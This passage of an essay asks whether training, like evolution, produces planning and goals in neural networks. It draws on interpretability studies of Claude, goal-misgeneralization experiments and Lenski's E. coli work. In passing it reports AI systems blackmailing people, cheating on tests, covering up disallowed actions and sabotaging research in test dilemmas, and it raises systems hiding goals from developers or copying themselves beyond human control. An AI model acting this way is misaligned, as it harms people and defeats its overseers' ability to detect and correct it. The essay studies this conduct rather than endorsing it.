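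Later work made the result less impressive. A 2024 study found that the network works out its board using what Vafa and colleagues describe as "bags of heuristics", many small rules that each cover a local pattern. This doesn't contradict the original finding, since local rules can keep a board up to date, but such a board may be reliable only where the rules apply.

Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on Othello games and then on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. They scored how consistently each network treated two games that had reached the same position, with 1 as a perfect score. A transformer that had seen 20 million games scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. Training raised the score of an older type of network from 0.23 to 0.63. When the researchers asked networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but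 still allowed exactly the right next moves. Training had tested the networks on legal moves, and they had learned enough of the board to get those right. This fits Nayebi's theorem that good performance forces a system to make only the distinctions its tasks test.

### The case for shallow circuits

Language models also learn mostly from prediction, but on text that covers almost every kind of task. In *LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits*, niplav argues from their structure that they are unlikely to contain a general search procedure. Niplav thinks general search needs long sequences of steps that each depend on the one before, and a model can do only a limited number of these before it must produce a word. GPT-3, for example, is 12,288 numbers wide, and adding up that many numbers in pairs takes 14 rounds. With several such sums in each of its 96 layers, it can do several thousand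 steps in a row per word. A model can continue its work over many words, but each word passes on only about ten bits.

niplav also appeals to behavior. Language models that fail at a problem tend to try one strategy after another and make little use of the details of the failure. When they have blackmailed people or cheated in tests, the actions looked opportunistic and poorly hidden, and they didn't seem to belong to a larger plan.

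*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) goes further and proposes that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should lower models' performance more than people's. A good test would be to have both play chess with slightly altered rules. But the theory needs a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on the results. Otherwise, its defenders can explain any success by saying that the task must have been similar to something in the training data.

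Readers of niplav's post raised two strong objections. The first is that the bottleneck of ten bits per word doesn't exist. When a transformer produces a word, it can use the internal activity it computed at earlier words, up to the layer it has reached. A decision made early in a sentence can therefore influence the rest of the sentence without appearing in the text. The second is that a system made of shallow parts need not be shallow itself. People also rely mostly on quick habits of thought, and they solve hard problems by chaining those habits together. Circuits that combine freely could in principle make up any program, including a planner. niplav concedes that long written reasoning might make the whole argument moot.

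### Planned words in Claude

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published the most detailed evidence so far of planning inside a frontier language model. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, deals mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They linked each word to a pattern of activity using the same kind of measure as Murphy and Brostow, averaged over a thousand texts. This let them identify words that the model was disposed to output but had not yet produced, and swap one such word for another.

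Researchers gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night" and let it complete the couplet. "Fight" was already present in the model's internal activity before it wrote any of the second line, "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the internal "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned ending was affecting earlier words. Like the Sokoban experiment, this one intervened on a plan, though the plan was only one line long.

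The same method exposes intermediate steps in reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model represents "spider" without saying it, and replacing that representation with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions. The researchers also tested whether the same swap worked across different questions, such as replacing the representation of France with that of China when the model was asked about a country's capital, language or continent. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. This suggests that many different operations can use the same representation, though far from reliably. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of the method in *Circuits Updates* that shows intermediate steps more dependably,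 so the original may have missed some.

The model does much of its work without these representations. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activity. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This resembles the difference between goal-directed actions and habits in rats, and means a language model can contain both shallow routines and something more flexible.

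The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare these representations to the *global workspace*, a proposed system in the human brain that makes selected information available for many uses. They point out that nothing in the model's design or training explicitly calls for a workspace, and write that it appears "precisely because it is functionally useful for flexible planning". If so, brains and language models have converged under the same pressure. The experiments show that the model uses the workspace, but not why training produced it. Testing the explanation would require training similar models with more and less need for planning. As with shared concepts, some of the resemblance may come from human text.

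niplav's account can accommodate most of these results. Going from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight legs takes two short computations, and a swap that works under many questions is what one would expect of circuits that combine well. The rhyme is harder to fit in, but it doesn't show that the model predicted where several different lines would lead and chose the best. Researchers had earlier found signs that an older Claude model considers more than one rhyme before it starts a line, which is closer to search.

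Newer models fit the shallow picture less well. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also mentions that AI systems, including Claude, have tried to cover up disallowed actions, unlike the poorly hidden opportunism niplav described. Covering something up seems to require predicting what others will notice, although a model could also have learned it as a routine from the many stories in which people do it.

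### Coins, cheese and represented goals

A plan for a rhyme is not a lasting goal, and lasting goals are hard to identify from behavior because different goals often lead to the same actions during training. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train a network on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the network often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skillfully. They called this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system's skills carry over to a new situation but its behavior serves something other than what training rewarded. Placing the coin at random in a small percentage of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

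Moving the coin served the same purpose as adding a second species of fig wasp, and it showed that the coin did not guide the network. But the experiment does not establish that the network had a goal, despite the name "goal misgeneralization", because a simple habit of moving right would produce the same behavior as a represented goal of reaching the end of the level.

In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues found better evidence of a goal in a network trained to move a mouse through mazes to reach cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. Eleven of the network's internal channels tracked the cheese's location, and the researchers could draw the mouse toward places they chose by changing the activity in those channels. By the usual test, this is a represented goal, but a weak one, because they could steer the mouse only partly and it was also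 drawn to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The study didn't show that the network predicts the results of its moves, so it didn't demonstrate planning. The Sokoban network does plan, but researchers haven't shown that it has a goal of this kind.

### Preferences and coherence in language models

To look for something like goals in language models, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in 2025 had models compare pairs of outcomes from a list of several hundred and fitted a scale of values to the answers. Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced a circular preference, compared with 25% for random answers, the same baseline as for the cichlids choosing mates. Probes could also partly predict these values from the models' internal activity, which is correlational evidence that the models represent such a scale.

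The stability of such preferences is disputed. Ariba Khan and colleagues found in the same year that models' answers to questions about values can shift with irrelevant details of presentation. Even perfectly stable answers would only describe behavior, like the choices in the coherence theorems. A model trained on the opinions of millions of people might rank outcomes consistently when asked without acting to bring any of them about.

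A study by Alexander Hägele and colleagues in early 2026 measured coherence in the mistakes models make. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Hägele's group defined a model's *incoherence* as the share of its error that comes from variance rather than bias. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same error, all from variance. Failures became more incoherent as models took more steps of reasoning or action. The effect of size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models failed less coherently than smaller ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that scale alone makes models consistently pursue a wrong goal, at least for the models of 2025.

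Coherence is an imperfect guide to internal structure. Adams's overtrained rats were coherent when they kept pressing the lever, but they were following a habit. A planner with a fixed goal could score as incoherent if its estimates were noisy. The 2025 and 2026 findings are also compatible, because a model can rank outcomes more consistently as it grows and still fail unpredictably at long tasks.

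### How far trained dispositions carry over

If a single internal state governed a model's behavior in many settings, training that changed it in one setting should affect the others. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, which Kutasov and colleagues published in May 2026, reports experiments that bear on this. The researchers put models in fictional dilemmas where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They then compared different kinds of further training for one older model, Claude Sonnet 4:

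| Further training | Rate of misbehavior in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good behavior in very similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with reasoning about values and ethics added | 3% |
| Thoughtful advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | About 3% |

The last kind of training worked as well as the third with one twenty-eighth as much text, even though a person always faced the dilemma in the training examples. In a separate experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

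niplav had guessed that safety training works by correcting shallow circuits one at a time. On that view, it is surprising that practice in giving advice should change what a model does when it acts for itself. Something that both activities share must have changed. But training can also produce narrow habits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on artificial dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

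The researchers who studied planned words in Claude also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. They never trained its behavior when nobody interrupted, but that behavior improved anyway, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the model's internal activity. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement. This intervention is evidence that a lasting internal state can guide a frontier model's behavior across situations. However, the state represents a way of acting rather than an outcome, so it is not a represented goal.

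Such successes may not be typical. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, where they used AI agents to develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These tests mostly checked whether the methods worked on new forms of the same problem, which is easier to achieve than a general change in a model's character. A method can make a model less deceptive on many tests without giving it a general aim of being honest.

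## How far gradient descent resembles natural selection

The biological cases are evidence about trained networks only if gradient descent resembles natural selection closely enough to repeat its results. But even natural selection doesn't always produce the same results when identical populations evolve in identical conditions. The longest test of this is an experiment with bacteria that Richard Lenski began in 1988.

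### Twelve populations of *E. coli*

Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor and gave them the same liquid food, in which glucose is scarce. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a fresh flask, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next move. They also freeze samples every 500 generations. The frozen bacteria survive, so an ancestor can later compete with its descendants.

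Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) report in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that all 12 populations evolved much higher fitness, measured as the ratio of two competitors' growth rates. Many genes changed in several or all of the populations, though rarely through the same mutation.

Selection had still not reached an optimum after 60,000 generations in constant conditions. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations. Average fitness rose by another 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The formula that best described the first 50,000 generations was

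*w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)⁰·⁰⁹⁵,

where *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations. It gives 1.66 at generation 40,000 and 1.72 at 60,000, and it has no upper limit.

Most of the populations have very similar fitness on glucose, their usual food, but they differ considerably on other foods. Blount and colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed 51 evolution experiments with 17 species. Replicate populations often reached similar fitness, but their traits were less similar and their genes less similar still.

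### Growth on citrate

The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it with oxygen present and grew several-fold. None of the other 11 populations had done so by 2025 (Minnich and Hovde, 2025, *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*).

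The ability to use citrate may have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time, or this population may have already acquired other mutations that made the ability easier to evolve. To test this, Zachary Blount and his colleagues revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in total. The ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so the outcome depended on the population's earlier history. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations.

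Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, explained part of the delay in the evolution of citrate use. Using citrate would have helped the original ancestor slightly, but bacteria with much more useful mutations for growing on glucose would have outcompeted citrate users. Those glucose mutations then made citrate use harmful. Later mutations made it slightly helpful again, and by then competition had eased enough for weak citrate users to survive and improve.

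*E. coli* evolves the ability to use citrate much more often when conditions select for it directly. In 2016 Minnich, Hovde and their colleagues grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food, and the ability evolved independently 46 times, in some cases within about a dozen generations. Whether trained networks learn to plan may also depend on how directly training rewards planning. Training might produce planners in nearly every run if only a planner can solve the task, but seldom if habits work almost as well.

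We can estimate how reliably the ability evolves because we also know about the 11 populations that never evolved it. One success in 12 trials is compatible with a true chance anywhere from 0.2% to 38%. By contrast, all 12 populations gained fitness, which would happen less than 5% of the time if the true chance were below 78%.

Lists of convergent traits in nature usually leave out the lineages that would have benefited from a trait but never evolved it. Planning that evolved in three lineages is a fairly reliable outcome if only five would have benefited from it, but a rare accident if 5,000 would have. Research on trained networks has the same problem when it reports the networks that plan without counting those that don't.

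### Training runs that differ only in their random seed

Researchers can repeat a training run far more easily than 30 years of evolution. They can change only the random seed, a number that determines the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. This is like starting another of Lenski's flasks.

In 2020 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. It varied this much even though the copies started with most of their weights from the same earlier training. Like the bacteria, the copies performed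 similarly in familiar conditions but differently in others.

Networks that solve the same task can also differ internally. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues studied small networks that add numbers as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Some networks placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles. Others used the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. Small changes to the random starting weights or the training settings could determine which method a network used.

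### Repeated outcomes without selection for them

Some outcomes are much easier to reach by random changes than others, so selection may not be the reason that many populations or training runs produce the same thing.

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, use monkeys at typewriters to explain why random mutations produce simple, repetitive structures far more often than complicated ones. A monkey has almost no chance of typing 0101… correctly for 1,000 digits, but a much better chance of typing a 21-character program that prints those digits. Genes are more like the program than the printout.

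Johnston and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which genes described square tiles that stick together. Selection favored shapes made of exactly 16 tiles, of which there are 13,079,255, all equally fit. Only 17 of these look the same after a quarter turn. If every shape were equally likely, those 17 would make up about one outcome in 770,000, but they made up about 30%. Real protein complexes also tend to be highly symmetric, and Johnston and colleagues think the same bias toward simple shapes is the main reason. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports a similar bias toward simplicity in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, simple computer creatures that model how bodies develop.

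Neural networks have such a bias too. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million networks on each of several tasks, from different random starts, until they made no mistakes on the training examples. They recorded how each network classified new examples. The frequency of each pattern of answers closely matched an estimate of its frequency among randomly chosen weights that fit the training examples. To a first approximation, then, gradient descent finds the patterns that are most common among weights that fit the training examples, and simple patterns are by far the most common.

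Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied how strong this bias has to be. Let *K* be a pattern's complexity, roughly the number of bits needed to describe it. There are about 2ᴷ patterns of complexity *K*. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and a network is about as likely to produce a simple pattern as a complex one. If the bias is half as strong, so that each probability is proportional to 2^(−*K*/2), patterns of complexity 40 turn up 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as often as patterns of complexity 20, because there are so many more of them.

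They tested this by training networks on 64 of the 128 possible combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs. About 18 quintillion patterns of answers fit those 64 examples, and training from 1,000 random starts led to many different ones. Much larger starting weights, which weaken the bias toward simple rules, led the networks to make more mistakes on new examples of simple rules. Networks with the normal bias most often settled on a pattern even simpler than the true one. This may help explain the CoinRun network, since "go right" is a simpler rule than "find the coin".

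These results weaken the argument from convergence, which holds that a shared selection pressure best explains repeated origins. They could still support the claim about training if planners were a simple solution that both evolution and training reach easily. But the network studies measure how simple a network's answers are, not how simple the mechanism behind them is. A planner and a lookup table that always give the same answers are equally simple by this measure, so a bias toward simple answers gives no reason to expect the planner over the lookup table.

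### Genomes, brains and weights

Evolution and training also differ in what they change. Selection changes genomes, which build brains that then learn for themselves. The human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, but the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify each one and must instead supply general rules for growing a brain and learning from experience. Gradient descent sets every connection in a network directly and can store a separate response wherever that reduces the error. This makes training less likely than evolution to produce agent-like structure, though the difference is smaller when there is far more training data than the weights could store. The argument is also weaker than it may seem, because an animal can learn a great deal without planning, as Lind's simulated ravens did.

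Gradient descent gets much more information from each trial than natural selection does. A bacterium's success or failure reflects all its genes at once, without showing which ones were responsible. Gradient descent calculates how each weight affects the error, so it can adjust many parts of a complicated mechanism together. This makes a planner easier to build if each step toward it improves performance. If a part helps only once other parts are in place, gradient descent doesn't favor building it before then, just as selection for growth on citrate could not favor the earlier mutations that growth depended on.

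A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Kulveit and Hadshar guessed that planning is uncommon in animals partly because it needs too much of this kind of resource. In an ordinary neural network of fixed size, every connection takes part in the calculation whether it is useful or not, so a planner uses no extra computation. That probably makes planning more likely in training than in evolution. But stored habits use no extra computation either, so there is less pressure on a network to replace a thousand of them with one general method. Time also matters less in training. A rat goes without food while it stops to think, but a language model isn't penalized for reasoning at length unless its developers penalize long answers.

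Gradient descent and natural selection probably differ most in what they reward. An animal's actions change what happens to it next, and selection favors animals that handle the consequences well. A language model's early training rewards it for predicting text that is already written, and its predictions don't change what comes next in that text. The model therefore has little need for goals of its own, although representing the writers' goals helps it predict what they wrote. Later training often rewards the model for completing tasks over many steps. This is closer to the pressure on animals and makes agent-like structure more likely, especially when the tasks vary too much for stored routines to work.

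### Modules, changing goals and the cost of connections

Agent-like structure requires separate parts, and simulations have identified conditions that favor them. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small logic circuits with four inputs, *X*, *Y*, *Z* and *W*. For one goal, a circuit had to report whether exactly one of *X* and *Y* was on *and* exactly one of *Z* and *W* was on. For the other, it had to report whether at least one of those conditions held. Circuits that evolved for a single goal worked well but weren't divided into separate parts. When Kashtan and Alon switched the goal every 20 generations, the circuits evolved one module for each pair of inputs and a small part that combined the results. They could then adapt to each switch within a few generations by changing only the combining part. Switching between random goals with no shared subproblems didn't produce this modular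 structure.

Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson showed in 2013 that modules can evolve even with a constant goal. Their networks took eight pixels as input and output whether a certain kind of pattern appeared on both the left and the right. Selection favored accuracy alone in some populations, and in others it also penalized connections. On a standard scale of modularity, the penalized networks scored 0.42 and the others 0.18. Many of the penalized networks had a separate module for each side. Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2018), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, report that modularity can also come from mutations biased toward simplicity.

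Brains use resources to build and maintain their wiring, but ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for having more connections. Developers often add a small penalty on large weights, which shrinks connections but seldom removes them. This difference alone would make training less likely than evolution to produce separate parts.

The effect of changing goals is harder to extend to gradient descent. An instruction-following model is trained on many tasks that share subproblems, much as Kashtan and Alon's two goals did. But their circuits had no input specifying the current goal, so they did well only by being easy to alter. A language model gets its goal from the instruction and is trained on many goals at once, so it doesn't have to be easy to alter.

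Neither simulation produced an agent. The modules corresponded to parts of the input, and none predicted the results of an action or represented a goal.

### Same picture, different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The original came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by calculating the color of every point from its position. Visitors chose the parents of each new set of 15 pictures from the previous 15, and the program randomly changed the networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections.

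Kumar and colleagues trained an equivalent network by gradient descent, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. Its picture was virtually identical to the bred network's. They then drew each neuron's activity as a picture to see how each network built the skull. The bred network represented left-right symmetry early and used it throughout. Some of its neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth, and changing one weight could open the mouth. The trained network was a patchwork that hardly used the symmetry, and changing a weight usually just distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a *fractured entangled representation* because it handles one regularity in several disconnected places and mixes up things that should be separate.

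"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning: The Fractured Entangled Representation Hypothesis" suggests that the order of development explains much of the difference between Picbreeder's skull network and the one trained by gradient descent. The skull's ancestors in Picbreeder were symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull, whereas gradient descent was aimed at the finished picture from the start. But the comparison doesn't show that evolution produces tidier networks than gradient descent. In a 2011 study, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with its pictures as fixed targets, and the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. Having a fixed target may therefore matter more than the method of search. Natural selection has no fixed target, but it also lacks Picbreeder's human visitors, who tend to notice and prefer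 symmetry.

The internal difference affects later training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the example of a network that computes *y* = |*x*|. If one weight sets the slope on both sides of zero, training on positive numbers alone can make both sides steeper, and further training can restore them. If the network's handling of the two sides is entangled, training on positive numbers tends to make its answers for negative ones worse. In their experiments, well-organized networks forgot much less over repeated cycles of this kind, as long as the changes were small and suited the network's organization.

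Gradient descent can find better organized solutions if training encourages them. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to compress another's internal activity, and rewarded the other network for being easy to compress. With this reward, a network that drew a butterfly developed more regular internal patterns. In a separate test of this method, a transformer that learned division modulo 97 needed about one-twelfth as many training steps to solve new problems.

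If agent-like structure were fractured, a network would have many partial models of the world instead of one that serves every goal. It might plan in some situations and follow habits in others that look much the same. If large networks are as fractured as the skull network, ordinary training is less likely to produce a single planner that works everywhere. Kumar and colleagues offer evidence that large networks are this fractured, but most of it is inconsistent behavior in language and image models, which can have other causes.

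### Breeding AI systems

Developers also select among finished systems when they decide which to release, copy and build on. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will turn this into natural selection and favor selfish, power-seeking AI. He pointed out that AI systems vary, that some do better than others, and that new systems inherit features from successful ones.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by controlling which ones reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think AI development resembles domestication more than evolution in the wild, because people choose the systems with some foresight. They add that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

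This is a good answer to the claim that selection must make AI selfish, but it doesn't make agent-like structure less likely. A shepherd wants a dog that gets the sheep into the pen even when they run the wrong way. Developers likewise want systems that can finish a long task even when something goes wrong. They may therefore select for planning more directly than natural selection did in most animals.

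Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and note that breeders have sometimes made potatoes poisonous by accident. An AI system that hid unwanted goals could likewise pass its developers' tests. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so selection among systems can't have made it selfish. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but unwanted goals could also arise within a single training run, before developers choose between systems.

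Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral" and copied themselves without human control. Selection would then favor the systems that copied themselves most successfully. Those systems would not have to be able to plan, since bacteria have spread almost everywhere on Earth without planning.
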